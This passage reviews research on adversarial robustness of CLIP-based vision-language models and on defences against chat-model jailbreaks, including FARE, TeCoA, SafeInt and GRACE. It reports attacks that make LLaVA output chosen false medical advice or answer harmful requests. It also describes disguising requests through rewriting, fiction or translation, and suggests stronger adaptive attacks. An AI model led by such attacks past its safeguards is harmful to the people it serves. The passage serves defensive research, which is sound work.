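| FARE-4 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 102.4 | 40.9 |

Matching the original embedding mainly protects performance on clean pictures. FARE-4 is 6.9 points more accurate than TeCoA-4 on clean pictures but only half a point more accurate under attack, and FARE-2 is clearly less robust than TeCoA-2 at this limit. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA has the advantage of training on the labels, and TeCoA-4 scores 44.3 per cent under attack while FARE-4 scores 33.3. FARE still reduces clean accuracy, by 12 points for FARE-4.

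The caption results favour FARE more strongly, probably because the language model in LLaVA depends on the whole embedding. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output a sentence chosen by the attacker, such as false medical advice. With perturbations limited to 4/255 and 10,000 steps per picture, they succeeded in all 150 attempts against plain CLIP, in three against FARE-2 and in none against FARE-4 or TeCoA-4.

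Perturbed images can also make LLaVA comply with harmful written requests. With plain CLIP, a perturbation of up to 16/255 raised the number of harmful requests LLaVA answered from 12 to 24 out of 40. With FARE-4, the number rose only from 13 to 15, though it reached 23 at 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

### Re-tests in 2026

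Larger perturbations and stronger attacks reduce these gains. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retrained FARE-4 for larger images and tested it inside LLaVA with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its COCO caption score fell from 108.7 on clean images to 48.6 under an attack that used one reference caption. A stronger attack, which used several captions and attacked the hardest images again at higher numerical precision, reduced the score to 17.9. Attacks that tried to make the model output a chosen sentence also mostly succeeded at 8/255.

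An encoder of the same architecture, trained adversarially from the start on captioned web images, scored 120.3 on clean images and 53.1 under the stronger attack. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower score to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's embeddings. But the web-trained encoder also had far more adversarial training, which could explain the gap by itself. Dropping the requirement is not enough, because an encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, with no tie to CLIP, scored 11.3.

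The ranking of FARE and TeCoA also depends on the task. At 8/255, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports FARE 6.2 points ahead on captioning but TeCoA 0.8 points ahead on visual question answering. Both results cover only deliberate attacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested natural variation in images and found that robust CLIP did worse than plain CLIP in most cases.

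*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compares several methods on zero-shot classification, using a smaller CLIP encoder at 2/255. It also measures the squared distance between each perturbed embedding and CLIP's clean one, after scaling both to length 1. The last column gives the share of CLIP's correct clean predictions that each network still made under attack.

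| Method | Clean | Under attack | Squared distance under attack | Predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.20 | 26.33 | 0.476 | 34.50 |
| FARE | 57.09 | 29.34 | 0.194 | 39.70 |
| AGFT | 56.35 | 33.60 | 0.613 | 44.97 |
| Matching plus text labels | 58.69 | 34.44 | 0.209 | 44.56 |
| TRAG | 59.60 | 35.09 | 0.271 | 46.26 |

AGFT trains on the probabilities that the original CLIP assigns to a set of sentences. Its embeddings are about 1.8 times as far from CLIP's as FARE's are, yet it keeps more of the correct predictions than FARE does. Combining the matching loss with TeCoA's loss gives five points more robustness than FARE and slightly better clean accuracy. The training schedules differ, so labels may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result agrees with those for ordinary classifiers, where matching works better when it is added to adversarial training with labels than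 when it replaces it.

Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, penalises image embeddings most for moving in the directions where text embeddings respond most to small changes in the text encoder's input. They calculate these responses for the embeddings of 1,000 class names. TRAG's weights therefore come from the text, which determines the label, whereas a Mahalanobis loss takes its weights from the spread of clean pictures. However, TRAG beats plain matching with text labels by only 0.65 points under attack and 0.9 points on clean pictures.

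### Drift under random noise

A matching loss should leave perturbed pictures in ordinary parts of representation space. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested this by adding random noise to pictures and measuring how far their embeddings moved, a distance they call latent drift. In plain CLIP, weak noise moved the embeddings of attacked pictures slightly less than those of clean ones, while strong noise moved them much more. They infer that an attack pushes the embedding into a small, isolated pocket, where weak noise does not disturb it but strong noise does.

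With FARE, the embeddings of clean and attacked pictures drifted by similar amounts at every noise level. This suggests that the pockets have largely disappeared, but attacked embeddings may still be in the wrong place. If an attack moves a dog's embedding into the middle of the cats, it may respond to noise just as a real cat's would. Similar drift is therefore a poor measure of robustness. FARE's accuracy under attack averaged only 25.86 per cent on eight datasets. DeltaCLIP, an encoder with much more extensive adversarial training, reached 49.86 per cent, although it also showed no separation between clean and attacked drift.

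Much of FARE's resistance may arise well before the final embedding that its loss constrains. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of plain CLIP with the corresponding parts of FARE, starting from the input. On one dataset, replacing the first layer alone raised accuracy under attack from zero to 55.0 per cent, and replacing the next component as well raised it to 80.7 per cent. FARE's first layer had learned to suppress fine detail, where much of a perturbation lies. The 80.7 per cent figure is suspiciously high, since Schlarmann and colleagues measured 64.1 per cent for the complete FARE-4 on a similar dataset at the same limit, so the attack may have been too weak to show how robust the mixed networks were.

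### Alignment with a target and recovery of the target

An attacker can also push a picture's embedding towards a chosen sentence, say "a photo of a truck", and cite the higher similarity as evidence that the picture now contains something truck-like. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) checked such claims with a ResNet-50 classifier that the attack never used. It measured how much the attack raised the classifier's score for the target class relative to its other scores, then subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes. For comparison, blending a picture half and half with a real picture of the target scored 5.37 on this measure, and 4.65 in a repeat on other pictures.

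| Encoder attacked, limit 64/255 | Similarity to target sentence | Evidence in the separate classifier | Target among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.488 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.384 | 3.40 | 19.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.322 | 5.24 | 29.3% |

The attack on plain CLIP achieved the highest similarity to the target but left the least evidence of it in the picture. Among pictures attacked through CLIP, larger gains in similarity were not associated with more evidence. Among those attacked through FARE or TeCoA, the correlation between similarity gain and evidence was between 0.24 and 0.51. To bring a picture close to "truck" in a robust encoder, an attacker apparently has to add features that another network also associates with trucks, so distances in that encoder better reflect the picture's content.

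This holds only for large perturbations. At 4/255, the evidence was close to zero for every encoder, including FARE and TeCoA. A longer attack on FARE at 64/255 raised the similarity from 0.383 to 0.542 but lowered the evidence from 3.38 to 2.99, so similarity is still an unreliable sign of content when an attacker optimises it directly. Yang and Zhou also caution that they compared published networks whose training differed in several ways, and that they could not confirm the perturbation limit used to train their copy of FARE.

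### Text has no agreed size limit

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get an answer by disguising the request, which is known as a jailbreak. Like a perturbed picture, the disguised request keeps its meaning but changes the model's response. However, text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Counting altered words doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translation changes every word and preserves it. An attacker who types the request also has no need to hide the change.

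Without a limit on perturbations, the set over which to take a maximum is undefined. Researchers instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a particular list of attacks. A low rate shows only that those attacks rarely succeeded.

### Moving disguised requests towards plain ones

A language model computes a vector for each word or word fragment at every layer. In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the vector of the last fragment in a request. In four chat models, a simple classifier could tell harmless requests, plainly harmful requests and disguised harmful requests apart with over 95 per cent accuracy from about the tenth layer onwards. Wu and colleagues reason that the models fail to refuse disguised requests because they represent them differently from plainly harmful ones.

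Their method, SafeInt, leaves the model's weights alone and changes the vector $h$ at layer 12:

$$\tilde h = h + U^\top(Wh+b-Uh).$$

The rows of $U$ pick out a few directions. The formula replaces the components of $h$ in those directions with learned values, $Wh+b$, and leaves all other components unchanged. Training uses the loss

$$\alpha\sum_{l}\big(L_{\text{class}}^{(l)}+L_{\text{contrast}}^{(l)}\big)+\beta\,L_{\text{keep}},$$

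where the sum runs over selected later layers. The first term is low when the classifier labels both disguised and plain harmful requests as harmful. The contrastive term pulls disguised requests towards plainly harmful ones and away from harmless ones and from their own original positions. The last term is the squared change in the representations of harmless and plainly harmful requests, which should stay where they were.

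SafeInt's target is a whole class, as in the cluster methods for images. Its disguised requests all come from one automated attack run before training, whereas adversarial training generates new attacks as the model learns.

Wu and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on 50 harmful requests, including rewriting by another language model, fictional scenarios and translation. On Vicuna, a chat model with weak safeguards, success rates fell from between 30 and 90 per cent to between 0 and 8 per cent. Llama 2 was already harder to attack, and its highest rate fell from 34 per cent to zero. Vicuna's score on a test of general answer quality dropped only from 5.21 to 5.09. Such a test may miss refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

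Removing the term that keeps other representations in place lowered that score to 4.09 and slightly weakened the defence. Removing the contrastive term raised the success rates of the three attacks tested by 2 to 6 percentage points, or one to three requests out of 50.

Wu and colleagues ran a small adaptive test, repeating two of the six attacks against Vicuna with SafeInt in place so that the automated search could respond to the defence. One attack never succeeded, and the other succeeded on none of the 50 requests in one set and 6 per cent in another. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 6 per cent. Both attacks kept their usual objective. A more demanding test would search for wording whose representation SafeInt treats as harmless, much as a feature adversary imitates a clean picture of another class.

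### Separating safe and unsafe content

GRACE, from Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, works on the model's answers as well as the requests. It averages the hidden vectors over all layers with learned weights, which gives one vector each for a safe answer ($h_s$), an openly unsafe one ($h_u$) and one obtained through a jailbreak ($h_j$). To a loss that teaches the model to prefer safe answers, it adds

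$$\lambda_1\big([M-\|h_s-h_u\|]_+ + [M-\|h_s-h_j\|]_+\big)+\lambda_2\,[\|h_u-h_j\|-m]_+ .$$

The first two brackets push safe answers at least $M$ away from both kinds of unsafe answers. The third pulls the two unsafe kinds to within $m$ of each other. Khanna and colleagues measured a distance of 0.57 between the safe and jailbroken clusters before training and 5.31 after. With $M=5$, the first distance gives a loss of 4.43 and the second gives none.

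They report 35 to 39 per cent fewer successful attacks, while preference training alone lowered the attack success rate on one model only from 67.4 to 63.8 per cent. The 35 to 39 per cent reduction appears to be relative, so if 67 per cent of attacks on a model initially succeeded, about four in ten still would.

The evidence for GRACE is weaker than for SafeInt. Its jailbreak training examples came from the same benchmark of 9,000 attack prompts used to evaluate it, and fixed prompts cannot adapt to a defence. The safe examples came from exam questions and the unsafe ones from a collection of toxic text, so training may have separated the clusters partly by subject and style. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also keep the language model frozen and train only the layer weights and an added component. Reweighting the layers can move the clusters apart but can't change what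 a frozen model writes, so any improvement in its answers must come from the added component.

### Perturbing hidden states directly

Another approach restores a numerical limit by moving the perturbation inside the network. Training adds a vector $\delta$ to a hidden state $h$ and solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,h+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the desired answer, such as a refusal. Gradient steps can search for $\delta$ much as PGD searches for a change to an image, which is harder with words because they cannot change by small amounts. Khanna and colleagues list such methods among existing defences, and name high computing cost and sensitivity to the task as their drawbacks. The limit is also hard to interpret. Some vectors within it correspond to no possible text, while a reworded request may move the hidden state well beyond it.
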